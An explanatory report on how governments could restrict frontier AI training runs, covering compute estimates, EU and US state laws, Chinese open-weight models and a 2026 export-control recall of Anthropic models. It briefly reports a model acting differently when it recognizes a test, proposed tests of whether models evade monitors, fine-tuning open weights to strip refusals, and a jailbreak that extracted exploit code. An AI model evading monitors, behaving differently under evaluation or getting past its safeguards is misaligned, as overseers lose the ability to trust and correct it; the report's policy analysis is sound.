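# Government Restrictions on Frontier AI Training Runs and Competition from Chinese Open-Weight Models

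## What a training run is and where a government could stop it

A training run is the computing job that sets an AI model's parameters, using data or practice on tasks. The largest runs produce frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and only a few companies carry them out. In the United States these are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. In 2026 members of Congress, employees of these companies and some of their chief executives called for limits on this work, mostly because they feared that AI would become dangerous faster than anyone learned to control it. The usual reply is that China would carry on. Chinese developers trail the American ones by some months, and they publish many of their best models for anyone to download. Whether a government could restrict training runs, and whether Chinese competition would defeat the restriction, depends first on how companies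 build these models.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for combining them with a text to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model, measures its error in predicting each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. The average error is called the pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, useful for forecasting how strong the model will be.

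A freshly pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program. An automatic check or another model scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless.

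Deployment comes next. Running a finished model is called inference. The company's own staff usually get the model first, for research and programming. Customers get it later, either through the company's servers or as a downloadable file.

Training a frontier model and deploying it require very different resources. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued for halting frontier development, says that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the usual AI chips), while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. During training the chips must constantly exchange results, so developers put them in one data center, or a few with fast links between them, and need enough power there to run them all. Serving millions of customers also takes a great many chips, but each group of chips holds its own copy of the model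 and can sit almost anywhere. Barnett thinks relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, and they are not needed to keep a finished model running.

### How much computing a run takes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers). The standard estimate for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens, with a token counted again each time the model sees it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, shows where the 6 comes from. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working backward to find how each parameter contributed to the error costs twice as much again, another 4. The word "active" matters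 because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and only the 32 billion go into the formula.

Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and Epoch AI estimates that large runs achieve 30–50% of peak. At 40%, the example run would take about 1.4 million chip-days, or 70 days on 20,000 chips. To estimate power, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's 700 watts by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.08 to cover cooling and other losses in the building. For 20,000 chips, that comes to about 28 megawatts. The example is realistic in size, since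 most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that this figure includes RL.

The formula does not include RL. That mattered little when the European Union drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90–99% of training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. It can matter a great deal now. The coding-tool company Cursor reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it had scaled up RL twentyfold on an unchanged pretrained model, until this later training took more compute than the pretraining had. For such a model, 6ND gives less than half the true total. The formula also misses the compute used to generate artificial training data, including data for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's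 outputs.

A larger omission is everything that happens before the final run. Companies test ideas at small scale, abandon most of them, and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had disclosed their accounts when they went public. These figures are shares of money rather than of FLOP, have wide error bars, and cover only three companies, but in all three, final runs made up a minority of the spending.

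Frontier spending has grown since. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the pretraining run in the example would cost $50–100 million, at most about 1% of Anthropic's spending that quarter. So a government that limited only the size of final runs would leave most of a company's research computing alone. It would also have trouble estimating the size of runs from outside. Epoch AI considers its compute estimates accurate to within a factor of three when a developer publishes the details, and to within a factor of about 31 when it has to guess the hardware and duration, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4.

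### The points at which a state can act

A government can intervene in the sale of chips, the building and powering of data centers, the training run itself, the developer's internal use of the finished model, its release, its export, and what customers do with it. Rules on chips, data centers and runs restrict training directly, while rules on release, export and customers' use only reduce the reward for it. Limits on internal use fall between the two, because they don't affect the finished run but do slow the next one.

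Chips are the easiest thing to monitor at the source. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. A state can refuse sales or attach conditions to them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists some technical options, including FLOP limits built into the hardware, licenses that the chip itself checks, a registry of chips, and identity checks on buyers. These measures do little about chips already in place. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a general rule on chips would also affect everyone else who uses them.

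Data centers need land, building permits and grid connections, so local and national authorities already have some power over them. Refusing a permit prevents future capacity but doesn't affect a run in a data center that is already open. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) records that some frontier developers mainly rent their computing from other companies, so a state could also direct an order at the provider instead of the developer. Much depends on single sites. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of a million H100s, according to Cursor, which is training a new model with SpaceXAI.

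A government could target the run directly by forbidding runs above a certain size or ordering a company to halt one in progress. Halting a run is technically easy. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI put its own largest frontier RL run on hold in August 2026 while it studied signs of misalignment, meaning behavior its developers did not intend. It is harder for a government to establish the legal authority to stop a run and to know that the run exists.

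Barnett argues that this is the last good place to act. Ordinary training scatters copies of the weights over many chips and saves numerous checkpoints, and the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. A company that deleted a dangerous model in good faith could not prove it had done so. Once the model exists, a state that wants to contain it has to police every cluster able to run it, including very small ones. The practical argument is strong, but it assumes that someone can tell before training that a model will be dangerous, and Barnett concedes that nobody currently knows what capabilities a system will have before it is trained. A limit on the size of runs would also weaken every year unless the state lowered it or restricted research as well. The estimates Barnett cites for algorithmic progress imply that the compute needed for a given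 level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end of that range, a developer could match the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP model a year later with 1.6 × 10^25, and at the fast end with less than 10^24.

Internal use matters because the models now help to build their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process. If that goes far enough, the result is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster. Some people fear, and others hope, that this will lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. A rule on release would not prevent this, since a company can keep a model from the public and still use it internally. *How to pace the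 US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit on internal use. It suggests that, for AI research, companies use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.

Governments have the most practice regulating release, export and customers' use, because the law already covers products, borders and buyers. A state can demand tests before a launch, keep a model from foreign users, or forbid its own agencies and contractors to use it. Each measure reduces the developer's revenue, which over some years means fewer chips. In the short run, though, it may leave more chips for research, because a company that can't sell its newest model can reassign the chips that would have served customers. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing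 shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so an export rule can apply to a laboratory's own foreign staff.

### Open weights

All of the measures on release and use depend on the weights staying on the developer's servers, where the developer can cut off a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. When a developer instead publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. They can also train it further, whether to specialize it for a kind of work or to remove its refusals. Cursor openly acknowledges that it did the former, building Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

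Nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights. The developer can take the file off its site, but downloaded copies keep working, and no list of them exists. Barnett thinks the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further if the developer had shared them with only a limited group, though they could hardly verify that no one had made another copy. After thousands of downloads, the authorities can no longer stop the spread, but a state can still forbid its own companies to use the model or pressure the firms that host it.

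### Ban, pause, pacing, licensing and reporting

Proposals to restrict training differ in how much they forbid and for how long, but public debate often treats them as the same. A ban is a legal prohibition on developing some class of AI system, with no set end. A pause halts training or development until a date arrives or a condition is met. Lifland and colleagues describe a simple way to enforce a pause, though they regard the method as a stopgap. Companies would have to spend all their compute on serving outside users, which would leave none for improving models.

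Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. The term spread in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support the development of tools for pacing. In one version, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and would cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

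Another version would regulate how a company divides its compute, which Anthropic calls "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Lifland and colleagues suggest that at least 70% might go to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results the company must publish, leaving 5% for everything else. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example in which work that improves capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and outside auditors check the company's records. Unlike a cap on single runs, such a rule also covers experiments. Its weakness is the definition of capabilities work, since companies would have a strong incentive to relabel projects. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose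 of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no exact boundary exists and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that really is.

Licensing means that a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model. It bans nothing in advance, but officials can refuse permission, and slow decisions can amount to an unannounced pause. Under a reporting duty, the developer must give the government certain information and may then go ahead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts such duties into four kinds: notice before a frontier run, information about physical and digital security, reports of large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. The paper also suggests that governments could make access to the newest chips conditional on taking part, which would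 make a reporting scheme somewhat more like licensing. A reporting duty doesn't stop a run by itself, but without one a government would often not know about a run it might want to stop.

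## Laws that set duties by training compute

Most legal duties already tied to the size of a training run are reporting duties. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the largest models to disclose how they manage risk, and these models are usually identified by training compute. This measure is convenient because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, when there is no model to examine. The American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, comes from a 2023 federal reporting rule that the government has since dropped. None of these laws lets officials halt a run for being too large. The EU's law comes closest, since it allows the European Commission to demand that a developer take a finished model off the market.

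### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Its duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information about its model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes when cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure.

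A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Under Article 55, it must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The fine for a breach can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Exceeding the 10^25 figure creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and a provider can argue that its model poses none. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, on evidence such as its test results or number of users, and can change the figure itself without a new act of the European Parliament. These provisions become important when a threshold goes out of date.

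Open-source models get a partial exemption. If a provider publishes the weights under a license that lets anyone use, modify and share them, it need not supply the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies. It must still provide a copyright policy and a training-data summary. Open-source models with systemic risk get no exemption.

Article 93 gives the Commission its strongest power. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an official evaluation, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It may first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer binding commitments, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Providers of models already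 on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly sought to postpone separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. As proposed, it did not change the 10^25 presumption or Article 93.

Withdrawing a model from the market does not stop a training run. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could therefore finish a run that alarmed the Commission, keep the model out of Europe, and use it in a laboratory elsewhere to build the next one.

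### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model, or begun to, and had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces these definitions.

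Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California State Assembly summarizes this risk as harm involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to the analysis. All frontier developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, according to the National Law Review. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The legislature dropped an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation, according to *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

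*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains this design as a response to two risks. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose evidence that the state can check. The law also affects training indirectly. A company that breaks its own published framework violates the statute, so a promise to halt a run under certain conditions becomes enforceable. However, the $1 million penalty is small, equal to about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

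New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same 10^26 threshold and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the same $500 million revenue test. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that RAISE lacks the whistleblower protections that most similar schemes include.

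Illinois's SB 315, also effective from the start of 2027, follows the Californian pattern but restores the independent audits that California dropped. Large frontier developers will need one every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three statutes as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

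None of the three gives officials the power to stop a training run. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closest among state bills. It would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability before they began training a covered model.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents further rules that Newsom's own administration recommended on November 18. They include state-written baseline standards and independent testing through training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The press release describes the shutdown authority as new, which confirms that SB 53 doesn't contain it.

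On December 7 Californian legislators introduced bills that would restrict AI development directly, though none is law yet. *RTFB*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), goes through the text of SB 27, which would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in research. The bill might also allow the state to limit capabilities outright. Another bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 as urgent, but would have rejected such a bill a year earlier for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively.

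### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state law by passing a federal statute, which is called preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

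The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, is the attempt most relevant to training. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that it would establish a federal framework and, for three years, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026, and the next Congress begins on January 3. As written, it could conflict with California's new proposals on testing and controlling development. The state statutes stand for now, but a company planning its compliance for 2027 can't be sure which will last.

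### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold is a proxy for capability, but algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-documented estimate of how fast this happens. The estimate required measuring capability on one scale over several years, which no single benchmark allows because models soon reach the top score.

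Their method combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits them to the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

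Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To isolate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in the same generation shared a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

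Suppose a worrying ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold. A year later, training a model with that ability takes about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and after about 15 months it takes less than the EU threshold. The table repeats the calculation with two of the other rates in the paper.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Models used to estimate k | FLOP needed after one year | Months until 10^25 is enough |
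|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Llama 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 20 |
| 6-fold | average of three families | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 |
| 20-fold | Llama 3.1 | 5 × 10^24 | 9 |

These figures are rough. The confidence intervals across the three families range from no fall to a 50-fold fall, and Ho and colleagues distrust the high Llama 3.1 estimate. The estimates also rely on the assumption that progress is equally fast at every scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this may be wrong because many innovations help large runs much more than small ones. If so, an average across scales could understate the savings near 10^26 and overstate them for small developers. The estimate also excludes distilled models, although distillation is one of the cheapest ways to obtain an ability that another developer's model already has.

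This erosion would matter less if the newest models always used more compute than the threshold, because a fixed threshold would then still cover the frontier and miss only models with older abilities. Legislators seem to have expected something like that. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. Anthropic also expected its compute to grow, telling the programmer Willison (2025) in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future ones would be much bigger.

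Even so, most of the Claude models of 2026 stayed below 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, which has made training compute a poor guide to what a model can do. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news site's detailed account of the article, Kaplan thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. The developer would still need enormous amounts of compute, but for experiments and artificial training data.

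The word "most" allows for exceptions, and in the LessWrong discussion that backslashN started, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26 FLOP. One such model makes a company a frontier developer under SB 53 and so requires it to publish a framework, but a transparency report is due only for a frontier model. On a plain reading of the definitions, Anthropic could release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP that outperformed all its competitors' models and owe California no transparency report for it.

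### Lower thresholds, capability tests and rules for developers

To address some of these problems, SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a rule will apply to them, how simple that judgment is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are also fair criteria for judging the alternatives.

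The simplest change is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, according to 机器之心. This would keep the rule predictable and cover many of the models that are now exempt. But at a sixfold yearly gain, it would offset only about 15 months of progress before the legislature needed to act again. It would also cover much cheaper runs. At the prices used earlier for the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP example, pretraining at 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $10–20 million, so without a revenue test the rule would apply to many smaller companies. Compliance would be no easier to verify, because outside estimates of compute can be wrong by more than the factor of ten between the two thresholds.

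A law could also measure the model instead of the training run. OpenAI's Pachocki favors pretraining loss as one basis for limits, partly because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan objects, citing models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but it also scored lower on Anthropic's internal capability index (137 against 149). A loss limit between those two values would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the companies measure loss on different data and that the index scores come from differing test setups. This weakens comparisons between companies, but both models here are OpenAI's.

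A limit on loss would also be easy to evade. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer could let it get worse with almost no downside, for instance by changing the last stage of training, and then recover the ability through reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still do nearly anything. They nevertheless consider a loss limit better than nothing and harder to game than a developer's written argument that its model is safe.

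Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a broad capability score for the finished model and a test of whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it. Developers would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that work humans still oversee. Outside evaluators, embedded in the company with nearly the same access as employees, would check the results on unreleased models. There might also be a waiting period between the end of training and the model's first use in capabilities research.

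This package measures what legislators care about, but it gives up the main advantage of compute, which is that regulators can use it to decide in advance which runs to watch. A capability score exists only after most of the training is finished, so regulators can use it only to hold back a release or internal use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Kaplan also reports that Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scored highest of four recent Claude models on awareness of being tested, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it does elsewhere.

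The remaining approach is to regulate the company. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes Michigan's House Bill 4668, which has no compute threshold. The bill would apply to a developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year, if at least one model cost it $5 million or more. A measure reviewed by the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) would select companies by valuation, capital raised or spending, combined with a capability threshold that a new commission would define. Such tests are easy to apply from company accounts and don't become less effective as algorithms improve. They also suit current practice, since companies now do most of their research computing outside the final training run. Spending is a better basis than revenue because a laboratory with billions in investment has almost no revenue until it has a product. A company-wide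 test can't show which model is dangerous, so it works best for deciding which companies must give evaluators access. Capability tests can then determine what happens to each model.

### Chinese developers that publish weights

On paper, both the European and the Californian rules can apply to a Chinese company. The AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, even free of charge, wherever the provider is established. California defines a frontier developer as any "person" who trains a large enough model, with no exception for foreign developers. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, has revenue well above California's $500 million threshold.

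Compute is the larger obstacle. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with 32 billion active parameters, would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP in pretraining:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 5.2 × 10^13

The model would need ten times as many training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP as to reach 10^25. Pretraining it on the 40 trillion tokens of the earlier example would take 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Reinforcement learning also counts and might push the model past the European threshold, but outsiders would have trouble proving it. An openly licensed model below 10^25 FLOP also gets the partial exemption, unless the Commission designates it individually.

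If a Chinese open-weight model exceeds the compute threshold, the Commission can demand its withdrawal under Article 93. The developer could comply by deleting the file from its official page, but copies already downloaded would keep working. Fines are a much more credible threat to a company with European customers or assets than to one that only posts files. California's attorney general would face the same difficulty and could seek only smaller penalties.

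Western companies that build on these models are easier for regulators to reach, but the rules apply to them unevenly. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that did as much additional training as Cursor reported for Composer 1.5 would easily exceed that threshold. California's narrower definition appears to require that the company itself use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so an American firm could add 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to a downloaded Chinese model and have no duties under SB 53. The cloud companies that host such models have no duties under it either. CSIS notes that SB 53 and RAISE bind only developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have placed obligations on companies that supply computing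 power.

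## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw two frontier models without using any of these statutes. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's newest models. Within hours, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. The order lasted 18 days.

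### The release and the recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. It released Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger protections, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack.

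Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A user who finds a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) may therefore reach only this "safety margin" of probably harmless requests. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behavior, is much more serious, but nobody had found one for Fable 5.

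Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, did find a narrower jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government within days of the model's release.

The two sides disagree about the conversations that followed. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official also told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such request and says the company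 received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, whether abroad or inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

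Commerce reversed the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, therefore returned first, but only for this small group. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

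Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff to help them. It promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

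### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Semafor reported another possible motive, a fear that a China-linked group could gain access to the models and copy their abilities. The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports* treats that claim as unconfirmed.

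Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other models could find them too. It later tested this and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify them, and that every model tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Amazon and the government also had the report and could have repeated the test.

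The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers had extracted, so officials could reasonably worry that a better version of the technique would expose more of Mythos's abilities. But Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the original safeguards were a weak reason for an emergency recall.

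Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for much the same thing in an essay earlier that month. But the company objected to using a narrow jailbreak as the standard, saying that every developer's models have such jailbreaks and that the same rule would stop nearly all new releases.

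### How a letter becomes a license requirement

The underlying statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Lutnick's letter cited an ECRA provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the statute through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter normally checks whether its product is on a control list and whether the destination requires a license. A Biden administration rule would have put some model weights on that list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

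BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. Section 744.22, the regulation Lutnick cited, allows this when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or a comment period. BIS has mostly used these letters for chips and chipmaking equipment, and it sent one to Nvidia as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

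The deemed-export rule extends these controls to foreign persons inside the United States by treating a release of technology or source code to them as an export to their home country. Sharing either with a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is therefore an export to Canada. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule, so it doesn't apply to a Canadian with a green card. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* points out that Anthropic could have kept the models online only by obtaining licenses that covered all the affected foreign users.

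### The legal doubts

The lawyer Brian Egan gave one of the first legal assessments of the order in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. He wrote before the letter became public and correctly guessed that Commerce was relying on ECRA. He noted that "is informed" letters were not new but usually concerned particular buyers, and that a restriction on every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Egan also criticized the government for publishing neither the order nor its reasons, and he saw no clear explanation for singling out Anthropic. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Egan suggested that Commerce could end such speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and on what a developer must do about it. But he thought Commerce might be left with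 private, one-off orders unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules.

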